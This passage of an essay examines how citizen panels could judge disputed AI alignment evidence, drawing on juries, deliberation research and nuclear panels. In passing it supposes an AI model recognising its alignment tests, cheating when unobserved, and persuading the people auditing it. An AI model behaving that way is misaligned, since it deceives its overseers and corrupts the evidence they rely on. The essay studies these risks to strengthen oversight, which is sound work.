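The members asked for a federal AI office, long-term research funding, public education about AI, and more money for sport and culture so that people would keep meeting in person. They also wanted to certify work made by humans, strengthen copyright, set up an independent body to audit ethical compliance, create a task force against cybercrime, and tax AI providers that cause lasting job losses. The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, but its English translation lists 19.

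None of these proposals deals directly with whether an advanced AI system would stay under human control, although 63 per cent of respondents to the survey before the assembly were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members did write in their preamble that they wanted to limit the decisions AI systems make on their own. They may have cared more about jobs and education, but none of the talks that EPFL AI Center describes covered alignment or how developers test for it, and members are unlikely to write a detailed proposal on a problem they hear nothing about.

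A further difficulty is that Salathé, the main expert witness, also belonged to the organising team. The members then proposed lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. In the exit survey, they also reported a more favourable view of AI than before.

This doesn't prove that the organiser biased the panel. People may become less afraid of a technology as they learn about it, and a Swiss panel that wants more AI research would naturally think of EPFL. The 39 members who completed the exit survey rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but that score measures only how neutral EPFL seemed to people new to the subject. A second panel with different witnesses would have been a better check.

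The EPFL AI Center had good reason to expect people to accept a university as host. In its survey, 57 per cent of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, and only 10 per cent trusted technology companies. The public would probably be more suspicious of a developer as host.

### Who decides what the panel hears

The sponsor usually sets the question and an organiser runs the meetings. An oversight panel of specialists often approves the briefing and lists possible witnesses. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (2022) found no detailed public account of how organisers choose the experts or the people who oversee them. The lottery for members therefore tends to be much more transparent than the choice of witnesses.

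The same people can also hold more than one of these roles. In autumn 2026, about 65 Brussels residents are meeting to discuss sustainable digital technology. FARI, a university AI institute, has joined the expert body that oversees the quality of the content and the process (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). FARI's staff will also advise during the discussions and help analyse the proposals. They may do all of this well, but FARI belongs to the body that would be responsible for noticing if its staff's advice were one-sided.

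Three citizens' juries on onshore wind farms, held in Scotland in 2013 and 2014 with 47 members in all, show how hard it is to find a balanced set of witnesses, even when the organisers want one. Each jury heard two witnesses in favour of wind farms, two against, and one the organisers considered neutral. An oversight board drew up a list of possible witnesses, and the organisers had to approach 25 people to get seven who could cover the three juries. One of the seven came from the board itself, because nobody else was available. All seven were men, because none of the women the organisers invited could attend.

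Jurors and other witnesses doubted that the neutral witness was neutral, and nobody had the job of arguing with him. In later interviews, the witnesses described their own evidence as sound and their opponents' as misleading or unsupported. They also complained that a witness who gave bad evidence faced no consequences. Several doubted that the jurors could follow the material at all, although the jurors' questions had focused on facts and on why witnesses disagreed.

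The French climate convention was much larger, with about 150 citizens meeting over nine months. It cost €6.7 million and produced 149 proposals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. About 30 researchers observed it, and their account (Giraudet and colleagues) is probably the most thorough study of how organisers and experts influence an assembly.

The organisers had the most influence before any expert spoke, when they divided the work into housing, transport, food, consumption, and labour and production. These themes concern how people use energy, so the members spent little time discussing how France should produce it, including the role of nuclear power. Similarly, if the organisers of an AI panel divide its work into monitoring, security and user protection, the members may spend every session on how to release a model safely and never discuss whether to release it.

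Giraudet and colleagues also found that the organisers didn't consistently explain why they invited particular experts, or tell members which speakers were academics and which were campaigners. Members asked for certain experts and didn't get them. Experts with opposing views usually spoke in turn without a chance to challenge each other's evidence, and some advisers promoted or dismissed measures according to their own preferences. In a survey at the last drafting session, 92 per cent of the 65 members who answered named the outside experts among their most important sources.

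But the members also influenced the agenda. At the first session, 72 of 136 surveyed members supported a higher carbon tax, and the organisers planned to make the tax a topic. While economists were debating it at the second session, a few members angrily interrupted to say that it wasn't their job to make up for the government's failures. The subject never returned to the agenda, and support for the tax fell. Giraudet and colleagues see this as a sign of the members' independence, which it was, but it also meant that a few members had stopped everyone else from hearing the rest of the evidence.

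The voting procedure gave the organisers another kind of influence. Members voted on 44 blocks of up to 13 measures each and learned the rules only a few hours beforehand. Anyone who disliked one measure had to accept it or reject the whole block. Members approved 43 of the 44 blocks, nearly all with at least 85 per cent of the vote, and Giraudet and colleagues think the block system helped produce those majorities. They also report that members received only rough estimates of each measure's effect on emissions, a few days before the vote, and no estimate of the combined effect. If an AI panel voted on "release, with these eight safeguards" as a single block, the result would be equally hard to interpret.

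### Finding witnesses for an AI panel

Many of the people who know most about a new AI model work for its developer. They ran the tests and know which went badly and which they left out. Outside evaluators often depend on the developer for access, as METR did with Anthropic. An academic with no such connection can criticise the published methods but can't examine the unpublished results. Organisers who exclude everyone with a financial tie therefore lose most of the people who have seen the evidence, but if they admit such witnesses freely, the panel may hear mainly from people who gain when the model is released.

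Experts also disagree widely about catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed list of who counts as an expert. Suppose a quarter of qualified researchers think that current methods leave a serious chance of disaster. If there are five witnesses, giving that view one place makes it look rarer than it is, and giving it two makes it look more common. An even split would exaggerate it further. But choosing witnesses in proportion to opinion could leave a minority too little time to explain its argument, which may be the better one.

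The easiest remedy is to have each witness tell the panel, before testifying, who pays them, whether they own shares in an AI company, and whether a developer gave them access or read their testimony in advance. This would probably deter the worst abuses. But almost every well-informed witness on AI would have something to declare, so members would still need a way to judge what those witnesses told them. Some members might dismiss an accurate account of a test because the witness works for the developer.

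A panel could also hear witnesses in opposed pairs, as the Scottish juries did. All the Scottish witnesses disliked the format, mostly because a complicated issue has more than two sides. It might work better if the pair disagreed about a specific claim. For example, a panel could hear the people who wrote Anthropic's section on automated research and development together with the METR reviewers who found its conclusion poorly supported. Both sides know the same document, and neither would have to argue that AI is safe or dangerous in general. They could also challenge each other directly, which the French experts rarely could.

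Letting members choose the witnesses reduces the organisers' power, but beginners don't know whom to ask for and may prefer people who already agree with them. The Danish panels chose from a committee's list. In an Australian project on nuclear power, jurors first heard witnesses picked for them, then chose more from a list of people who had contributed to a public inquiry. This order was sensible because the jurors had some idea of what was missing by the time they chose. An AI panel that had heard only from developers and evaluators might ask for a former employee, though a confidentiality agreement could limit what that person could say.

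Members often think of their best question after the expert has gone home, and a right to recall witnesses would let them ask it. In Scotland the witnesses answered leftover questions by email between the two meeting days, but none attended the second day. Two of the organisers acted as information officers and answered from the handbook and the witnesses' talks. That was useful, but it gave the organisers another chance to influence the discussion. AI evidence can also change during the process, as the GPT-6 Astra system card did within a week. Members who had already heard from OpenAI would need to ask what the change meant.

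Of these four remedies, recalling witnesses and pairing opposing witnesses on specific claims look the most useful for alignment evidence, because they test what a witness has said. Disclosure and a freer choice of witnesses mostly affect who gets to speak. All four depend on witnesses turning up, and most of the Scottish witnesses doubted they would give evidence again. An AI panel might therefore need to pay its independent witnesses, and a regulator might need to require the developer to send the staff who ran the tests.

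### When panellists ask a chatbot

Members go home between sessions, and some will ask a chatbot about what they have heard. In the Swiss survey, 70 per cent of respondents had used ChatGPT or a similar assistant in the past year. The 40 Swiss members deliberated without AI, but their weekend sessions were two weeks apart, and organisers cannot supervise members' phone use in between.

A chatbot could help a member who is too embarrassed to ask what a technical term means. It could also change the member's mind for bad reasons. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had either an AI system or a human try to persuade people in text conversations about British policy questions. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes, moved people's agreement 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a neutral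 chat did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI provides. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

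These experiments differ from a panel member's ordinary use of a chatbot because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade, and the people it talked to had no witnesses or fellow members to check its claims with. The effect also mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. But that fading would help little if a panel voted a week after its members consulted a chatbot.

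The risk is greater if the chatbot comes from the developer whose system the panel is judging. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company can decide which positions its models argue for, and warn that a misaligned AI system could use persuasion to influence the people auditing it. Members of an alignment panel would be in that position, so they shouldn't use the model they are examining as a source of information about itself.

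A complete ban on chatbots would be hard to enforce, so organisers could instead provide a shared assistant from another developer, limit it to short answers with page references to the briefing, and let witnesses correct its mistakes in front of everyone. Nobody has shown that this would protect a panel, but the experiment with shorter, slower messages suggests it would remove much of the AI's advantage.

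Human witnesses can use the same technique, because the number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did best. A witness who rushes through 40 slides may therefore persuade the panel more than a careful opponent who makes three good points. Organisers could ask each witness to submit a few main claims in advance, so that opponents have time to check them. The Scottish organisers asked witnesses for slides before the meetings, but none sent any.

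## How non-experts can judge between experts who disagree

Some witnesses will contradict each other however fairly organisers choose them, and panel members can't rerun the experiments to find out who is right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways of deciding whom to believe. A person can try to assess either the disputed question or the reliability of the people testifying about it. Philosophers have mostly recommended assessing the people, because training gives experts a large advantage on the question itself.

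Goldman's *Experts* (2001) put the problem in the form later writers have used. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a lay person's reliance on an expert as necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice can have good reasons for trusting one expert more than another. He looked for these reasons in the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records, and found that each can mislead.

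### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

A novice who listens to two experts argue can't check many of their claims or tell how strongly those claims support their conclusions. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is a reasonable sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. Quick and fluent answers are a much weaker sign, because coaching can produce them.

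A novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. This works only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose a researcher is three times as likely to call a model aligned when it is aligned as when it isn't. If the researcher calls it aligned, a listener who had put the chance of that at 50 per cent should raise it to 75 per cent. If a second researcher, equally reliable and fully independent, agrees, the figure should rise to 90 per cent. If the second researcher would have repeated the first one's opinion whatever it was, the figure should stay at 75 per cent.

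Goldman proves a more general version of this. A second opinion adds weight only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The agreement of a guru's thousand devoted followers therefore adds no weight to his opinion. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For instance, the followers might have chosen their guru carefully, in which case a novice could learn something from how many there are.

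Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university awards a doctorate to people who have mastered the methods and facts that its own experts consider fundamental. If a whole field shares a mistake, universities will award degrees in that field to people who make the same mistake.

Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to study the drugs they expect to do well. Often both experts have something to gain, so their interests don't help a novice choose. A bias that a whole research community shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, is even harder for an outsider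 to see.

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence for judging experts. Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether a prediction was right. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. But novices can seldom find out an expert's record, and jurors in a trial aren't free to look for it.

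### Anderson's criteria

Anderson is more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She wanted criteria that anyone with a high-school education and web access could apply, and she tested them on climate change.

Her criteria cover expertise, honesty and what she calls epistemic responsibility, which means answering the evidence and arguments that other people raise. She ranks expertise on an eight-level scale, with lay people at the bottom, scientists from other fields in the middle and leaders of the relevant field at the top. The weight a person's testimony deserves rises most steeply near the top, among those who regularly publish research in the field. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Signs of irresponsibility include avoiding peer review, refusing to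 share data without good reason, and repeating a claim after somebody has publicly refuted it.

Anderson illustrates the last of these with a person who denies evolution and claims that no transitional fossils exist. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. An observer who knows nothing about fossils can see that this isn't an answer. But if the denier had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would have had the form of a rational answer, and the observer couldn't have told that it was false.

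The final step is to find out whether the trustworthy experts agree, by looking for literature reviews, surveys of experts and reports from leading scientific bodies. Anderson advises lay people to accept a consensus even if a handful of scientists dissent, and to suspend judgement until there is one. Agreement is easy to find on climate change. One survey of research papers found that 75 per cent endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25 per cent took no position, and none rejected it.

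Many Americans nevertheless doubted the science. Anderson blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with one's values. A citizen panel could help with the first two, since its members get a common briefing and meet people they would normally avoid, but they would still bring the values that can lead them to distrust experts.

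### Applying the criteria to an alignment dispute

Climate change was a convenient test because the experts already agreed. A dispute about alignment would be harder to judge. Suppose a developer's researcher tells a panel that a new model behaved honestly in 99 per cent of 5,000 test scenarios and is therefore aligned. An outside researcher replies that the result shows little, because the model recognised many of the scenarios as tests.

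The members can't check whether the model recognised the tests, but they can watch how the developer's researcher responds. Someone who merely repeats the 99 per cent figure is behaving like Anderson's denier. Someone who describes a second round of tests, disguised as ordinary office work, has given the right kind of answer. Watching the exchange would help the members catch evasion, but a researcher whose second round was badly designed could give an answer that sounded just as good.

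Counting the experts on each side would help less. If ten evaluators had all relied on the developer's own test results, their agreement would deserve little more weight than one evaluator's opinion. The field also lacks a stable consensus about how to assess such risks, so under Anderson's rule the panel would suspend judgement. A finding that the evidence is inconclusive would be useful, but somebody would still have to decide whether to release the model. The finding would favour release if critics had to prove the model dangerous, and delay if the developer had to prove it safe.

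Anderson's ladder works poorly for AI safety. If the panel took the relevant field to be computer science, it would rank a prize-winner who had never run an alignment test above a young engineer who had run hundreds. Peer review is also a poor guide, because developers and outside evaluators both publish important reports on their own websites. If the panel marked down every witness who released findings to the public before submitting them to a journal, it would mark down most of the people it needed to hear.

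Checking for conflicts of interest wouldn't show which researcher to believe either, because both may have them. The outside researcher might, for example, rely on donors who worry about AI.

Track records are more promising, as long as organisers ask for predictions that members can later check. Before a further round of testing, for example, each researcher could write down how often the model will cheat when it appears to be unobserved, and the panel could then see who came closer. Members couldn't check "this model is aligned" in the same way, because a year without a disaster would be compatible with both researchers' views. Comparing predictions would measure only the ability to predict test results, but members would probably learn more from it than from a list of degrees.

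### When a majority is more reliable than its members

A mathematical result suggests that a panel could be much more reliable than any of its members at choosing between experts. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the first version in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that he considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and one member's being right doesn't change the chance that another is, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

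Take 25 members who are each right 60 per cent of the time. A correct majority needs at least 13 correct votes, and the chance of that is

P = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k), for k from 13 to 25,

which comes to about 85 per cent. Here C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from 25. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, so the more tosses there are, the less likely it is that most of them land on the wrong side.

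The theorem also implies that if a question is so confusing that each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, the chance of a correct majority falls to about 15 per cent, and a larger panel would do even worse. Adding members therefore helps only if they are better than a coin toss at the particular question they face. Members who judge most disputes well may still do badly when, for example, a witness sounds honest but isn't.

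A citizen panel doesn't meet the condition of independence, even with secret ballots, because its members read the same briefing materials and hear the same witnesses. If the materials are misleading, all the members are more likely to make the same mistake. Even a hot, noisy room could push many of them towards the same error.

### The limit set by shared evidence

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) examines how shared evidence limits a jury's accuracy. In the model, the truth influences the evidence, which influences the votes. The paper gives the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. Every juror may reason well about the hair and still reach the wrong verdict, and extra jurors would only repeat the error.

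The model replaces Condorcet's assumption about competence with a different one. Each member now has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, although an ideal observer can also be wrong if the evidence is misleading. Write q for the chance that the evidence points towards the truth, and M for the chance that a majority reads it correctly. If members are equally good at reading all the evidence they might meet, then

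P(correct majority) = q × M + (1 − q) × (1 − M).

The second term covers cases in which the evidence is misleading but the majority misreads it and so reaches the right answer. Suppose the briefing misleads one time in five, so q is 0.8, and each of 25 members has a 60 per cent chance of reading it correctly, so M is 0.846. The panel is then right 0.8 × 0.846 + 0.2 × 0.154 of the time, or about 71 per cent, instead of the 85 per cent it would reach if the briefing never misled. Adding members brings M closer to 1 and the panel's accuracy closer to 80 per cent, but never above it.

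| Panel size | Independent members, each right 60% of the time | Same briefing, misleading one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 15 | 79% | 67% |
| 25 | 85% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

The 60 per cent and the one in five are illustrations, since nobody knows the true figures for a panel on AI. But the model shows where an organiser should spend money. Going from 25 members to 101 adds eight points in the last column, while keeping 25 and halving the chance of a misleading briefing adds nearly seven and also raises the ceiling from 80 to 90 per cent. An AI system that recognises its alignment tests is like the hair at the crime scene, because it could make the results misleading for everyone in the room, including the experts.

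Under the model, an outsider should also learn less from a lopsided vote. Suppose somebody thinks there is an even chance that a system is safe, and a panel of 25 then votes 18 to 7 that it is. That person should now be about 99 per cent confident if the members are independent, but only 79 per cent confident if they share the briefing. A unanimous vote would raise the second figure only to 80. Dietrich and List make the same point about criminal trials. If a court requires 95 per cent confidence to convict and the evidence can't justify that much, a unanimous verdict from ten million jurors can't justify it.

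Several panels with separately prepared briefings can be right more often than one panel of any size with a single briefing. If each of five 25-person panels has a 71 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority of the five would be right about 85 per cent of the time. The gain would disappear if all five briefings relied on the same developer's tests, so the panels would need evidence from separate testers as well as briefings written by different people.

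All these calculations assume that a correct answer exists. That is reasonable for a question such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested. It is much more doubtful for the question of how much risk people should accept, where the majority's answer may simply reflect what its members want.

### How jurors handle scientific testimony

Court juries provide most of the experimental evidence about how lay people respond to opposing experts. For *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) recruited 54 people around Princeton, New Jersey, to act as jurors. They watched an hour-long video of a mock trial in which a man claimed that workplace exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had caused his cancer. One professor testified for him and another for the company.

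The researchers made four versions of the video. The man's expert had either an impressive academic career or a modest one, and spoke in either technical or plain language. The technical versions used words like "hepatomegalocytosis" where the plain ones referred to liver disease. The scientific content stayed the same, and the company's expert was always eminent and spoke in technical language.

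| Testimony of the man's expert | Jurors siding with the man | Average estimate that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, impressive career | 91% | 96% |
| Technical, modest career | 64% | 49% |
| Plain, impressive career | 64% | 53% |
| Plain, modest career | 83% | 70% |

Cooper and colleagues concluded that jurors rely on an expert's credentials when they can't follow the testimony. When the testimony was in plain language, the expert with the impressive career had no advantage. The expert with the modest career appeared to do better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

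The verdicts are weaker evidence than the paper's reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. The group sizes imply that 11 of 12 jurors sided with the eminent technical expert and 10 of 16 with the modest one, and an exact test on those counts gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.09. The estimates of causation differ far more and better support the conclusion. The jurors also couldn't question the experts or discuss the case, so the experiment shows how individuals judge testimony straight after hearing it.

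Later work on juries that could ask questions and deliberate is more encouraging. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, reviews a study by Shari Diamond and colleagues of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may put questions to witnesses. Of the 257 questions jurors asked experts, only 5.8 per cent were about credentials or experience, and a third were about what had caused the harm in dispute. During deliberations, jurors who understood the evidence better helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

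The legal scholar Richard Lempert examined 13 long or technical trials that researchers or journalists had studied closely, and judged 11 of the verdicts to be highly or moderately defensible. When juries went wrong, the cause was often something other people in court had done. In one asbestos case, an expert for the workers testified that their lung disease gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that the disease progresses differently from person to person, so the jury awarded damages as if every worker would become as ill as the worst affected. The jurors reasoned sensibly from incomplete evidence, which is the problem Dietrich and List describe.

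Deliberation can also help people understand the evidence. In *Science in the jury box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues showed 480 people from a jury pool a mock trial involving mitochondrial DNA, a type of DNA that many people can share. The jurors understood the evidence moderately well but made some errors about definitions and about what followed from the evidence. Hans reports that jurors with less formal education began with a poorer understanding and gained most from the discussion. *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence* (2006) reports that jurors who had a notebook with the experts' slides, a glossary and a checklist understood more after deliberating than jurors who could only take notes.

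In one experiment that Hans describes, hearing an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the first expert's research was good. Pairing opposing witnesses on a specific claim could have the same effect on a panel judging AI safety evidence. Members might conclude that nobody knows anything, even when one side has much better evidence.

Experiments on forensic evidence suggest that the kind of criticism matters. A defence expert who said that a particular fingerprint was too poor to use, or that it ruled out the defendant, cancelled out the effect of the prosecution's expert. A defence expert who discussed the general error rates of fingerprinting had less effect. But in another study, a witness who described research on the limits of firearms examination weakened the prosecution's case. A critic of an alignment test should probably show the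 panel a specific faulty result and also explain why such tests can fail.

People also struggle with probabilities. If an expert says that a random person has a 1 per cent chance of matching the DNA from a crime scene, some jurors conclude that the defendant is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, which ignores all the other evidence. People could easily make the same mistake about a safety test. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of misaligned models and never fails an aligned one. If half of the models tested are misaligned, one that passes has about a 91 per cent chance of being aligned. If nine in ten are misaligned, the chance is only 53 per cent. A witness who reported the 90 per cent figure without explaining this could easily mislead a panel, even though the figure is correct.

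### What carries over from courts to citizen panels

An AI panel would resemble a jury in the most important respect, because lay people would hear opposing experts and then discuss the same evidence. It would also have some advantages over most juries, since members usually get written material, trained facilitators and time between meetings, and may be able to recall a witness. The Arizona questions suggest that people use such opportunities to ask about substance.

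It is less clear that juries' record of good verdicts carries over. Researchers often can't tell whether a verdict was correct, so they ask the judge in the case what verdict he or she would have given. In a large early study, judges and juries agreed in 78 per cent of both criminal and civil trials, and disagreement has been about as common in simple cases as in complex ones. This agreement suggests that jurors read the evidence much as a legal professional would. But the judge and jury hear the same evidence, so their agreement doesn't show how often it misled them both.

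Courts decide what evidence experts may present, and opposing lawyers have strong reasons to expose a bad witness. A citizen panel has these protections only if its organisers build them in. A jury also usually decides what happened in the past, while a panel on AI safety may have to predict how a system will behave in conditions that nobody has tested. Jurors can use their ordinary knowledge of workplaces and accidents to recognise an implausible account, but few people have comparable experience of how a neural network behaves when it isn't being monitored.

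### Diverse groups and polarised groups

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who has also proposed citizens' assemblies on AI, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a group's diversity can make up for its members' lack of expertise. She illustrates this with the film *12 Angry Men*, in which jurors reverse a nearly unanimous vote to convict. One juror grew up in a slum and knows how people hold a switchblade. Another, an old man, has noticed marks on a witness's nose and realises that she wears glasses. No juror made all these observations alone, and a dozen lawyers from the same school might have missed every one.

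Landemore draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individual ones. The best solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, while someone in a varied group can usually find the next improvement. The jury theorems support the related idea that members who reason in different ways are less likely to make the same errors, so a majority is more likely to outvote those who are wrong.

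But Hong and Page assume that the group recognises a better answer when someone finds one. Jurors could test the claim about the switchblade by acting out the stabbing, but a citizens' panel on AI couldn't test a claim about a model's internal computations that way. Variety would help members think of questions, such as whether the tests covered the languages their families speak or the jobs they do. It would help much less with judging a technical answer. Deliberation also removes some of the variety, because people who have shared everything they know begin to reason from the same material.

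The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worries about a different effect of discussion. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, he describes how a group that already leans one way tends to move further that way. Most of the arguments its members hear favour the side they started on, and people who want the group's approval adjust their views to match. In 2005, Sunstein and two colleagues had about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, with separate groups for each city. Afterwards, the liberal groups were mostly more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, and the views within each group were more alike.

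A shift like this towards unanimity would leave more people with the right answer if 60 per cent of the panel had read the evidence correctly at the start. But the same shift happens when 60 per cent have read it wrongly, and the final vote looks the same in both cases.

Defenders of citizen panels reply that the Colorado groups were like-minded and had no balanced briefing. They add that a lottery produces a mixed group and that facilitators can make sure quieter members speak. Sunstein accepts that Deliberative Polls don't polarise people in the same consistent way, and points to their moderators, balanced materials and varied membership. A Finnish experiment by Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) supports the defenders more directly. They grouped people with similar views on immigration, but gave them facilitators, discussion rules and a factual briefing. The groups that opposed immigration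 became more tolerant instead of more hostile.

Balanced material isn't enough on its own. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, which Hans also describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and the two sides ended up further apart. The participants judged the studies individually, whereas on a mixed panel people from the other side would challenge them. Most people probably also have weaker views about alignment tests than about the death penalty, although this could change if AI becomes more partisan.

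Organisers can check for polarisation by asking members to answer the main question privately before the first group discussion and again at the end. If small groups that heard the same witnesses moved in opposite directions, each towards the side it already favoured, the discussion probably had more influence than the evidence. If they all moved the same way, the evidence is a more likely cause, although by Dietrich and List's reasoning it could still have misled every group.

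## Two citizen verdicts on nuclear risk

Two large citizen panels on nuclear projects faced a task similar to judging an AI developer's safety claims, because much of the evidence for each project came from people with a stake in it. In 2016, about two-thirds of a South Australian jury said the state should not store other countries' nuclear waste under any circumstances. A year later, 59.5 per cent of a South Korean panel voted to finish two partly built reactors.

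### South Australia rejects a waste store

The Australian proposal came from a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, led by Kevin Scarce, a former governor of South Australia. In May 2016 it reported that nuclear power was unlikely to be profitable in Australia, but that the state could earn money by burying other countries' spent fuel. The Ecologist's *No way! South Australians reject international nuclear waste dump*, which opposes the plan, gives the quantities as 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste.

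The premier, Jay Weatherill, wanted the public to consider the report before the government decided. The newDemocracy Foundation, a non-profit that promotes citizens' juries, designed the process. *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017), written later by the foundation's research director, reviews what went wrong. A first jury of 52 people met in July and chose safety, consent, trust and economics as the issues the whole state should discuss. The second jury then had to say under what circumstances, if any, the state could take the waste.

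The invitation to this second jury, newDemocracy Foundation's *The Second Citizens’ Jury for the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission’s Report* (2016), offered members $500 but little influence. It promised only that the premier would receive their report unedited, table it in parliament and respond in public. The foundation planned to draw 350 jurors by lottery to match the census. Press reports use that number, but Carson counts 328.

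The jurors met for six days over three weekends, about 40 hours including breaks. They had the royal commission's report, the first jury's report, feedback from the wider consultation and a library of other material. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports more than 100 witnesses, including industry specialists, environmentalists and Aboriginal representatives, but the jury's own report lists about half as many.

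The two-thirds who said no in that report thought the profit forecasts rested on unsubstantiated assumptions, doubted that the government could manage such a project, and objected that Aboriginal people had not consented to it. The remaining third would have gone ahead under certain conditions.

Eight days after the jury finished, Weatherill announced that a referendum would settle the matter, according to Echo Education's *Should South Australia become the site of an international nuclear waste storage* (2016). The invitation had promised only a public response, so the announcement didn't break that promise. But the foundation's founder, Luca Belgiorno-Nettis, accused the government of ignoring its own jury, as InDaily's *Citizens’ jury designer says Govt has “stopped listening”* (2016) reported.

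The referendum never took place. In 2017 Weatherill called the plan "dead", according to an anti-nuclear article reposted on the activist site linksunten. The jury wasn't solely responsible, because the opposition leader had turned against the plan within a week of the verdict. The head of the state's business lobby blamed both the jury and the opposition leader.

### South Korea finishes two reactors

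Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power and halt construction of two reactors on the south-east coast, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The country's nuclear industry wanted the opposite. Work stopped in June, when the reactors were 29.5 per cent complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International. After an outcry over the lost money and jobs, Moon left the decision to a citizen panel under an independent commission. The Korean newspaper Aju Daily reported that he promised to respect whatever the commission recommended.

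According to Participedia, the Korean commission surveyed about 20,000 people, sampled by region, sex and age. Of the 5,981 who were willing to take part, it chose 500 at random within groups defined by sex, age and existing opinion on the reactors (for, against or undecided). Because the draw accounted for opinion, neither camp could claim that the other had filled the panel with its supporters. The Swiss organisers had asked about attitudes to AI but did not use the answers in their draw.

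The panel had 33 days in all. Members received a 70-page sourcebook with two neutral chapters by the commission and one chapter by each side. Half the copies had the two sides' chapters in reverse order, so that neither side always came last. Experts checked the numerical claims but not the other arguments. Members could also watch 11 online lectures, one on the process and five from each side, and 92 per cent of members took part.

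The nuclear industry complained about almost every stage. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), a professional body, said its side had raised 19 objections to the opponents' chapter. By its account, the opponents accepted two objections and added five as notes, and the other 12 disputed passages went to the members as if they were true. The delegation for resuming construction (2017) protested that the commission had asked ministries to stop the plant's operator and state-funded institutes from campaigning, while the government kept promoting its phase-out. Critics in newspapers said that halting construction before the debate had pressured members to vote against the reactors.

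For the final three days, 471 members stayed at a residential centre. They held four sessions, each with presentations from both sides, an hour of discussion in groups of nine or ten, and questions to the experts. An expert had two minutes to answer, the other side had two minutes to reply, and the first expert then had one more minute. Members therefore heard experts challenge each other directly, which mostly did not happen at the French climate convention.

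It didn't give them much time, though. Each group of ten had an hour, or six minutes per person, and members complained that they spent part of it agreeing on their group's questions. There must have been about 50 groups, each with one question for each side. At five minutes per question, the answers would have taken more than eight hours a session, so the organisers must have merged or dropped most of the questions. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) also criticises the lack of time, and adds that the process gave too little weight to people living near the plant, who had become more worried after an earthquake less than 50 kilometres away.

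The commission's chairman, Kim Ji-hyung, announced the result on 20 October in an official statement, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문* (2017). Members had voted by 59.5 to 40.5 per cent to finish the reactors. The commission had said it would recommend the majority's choice if the gap exceeded the sampling error, which it calculated as 3.6 percentage points. With only two answers, the error on the gap is twice the error on each share, or 7.2 points here, but the 19-point gap exceeds that too.

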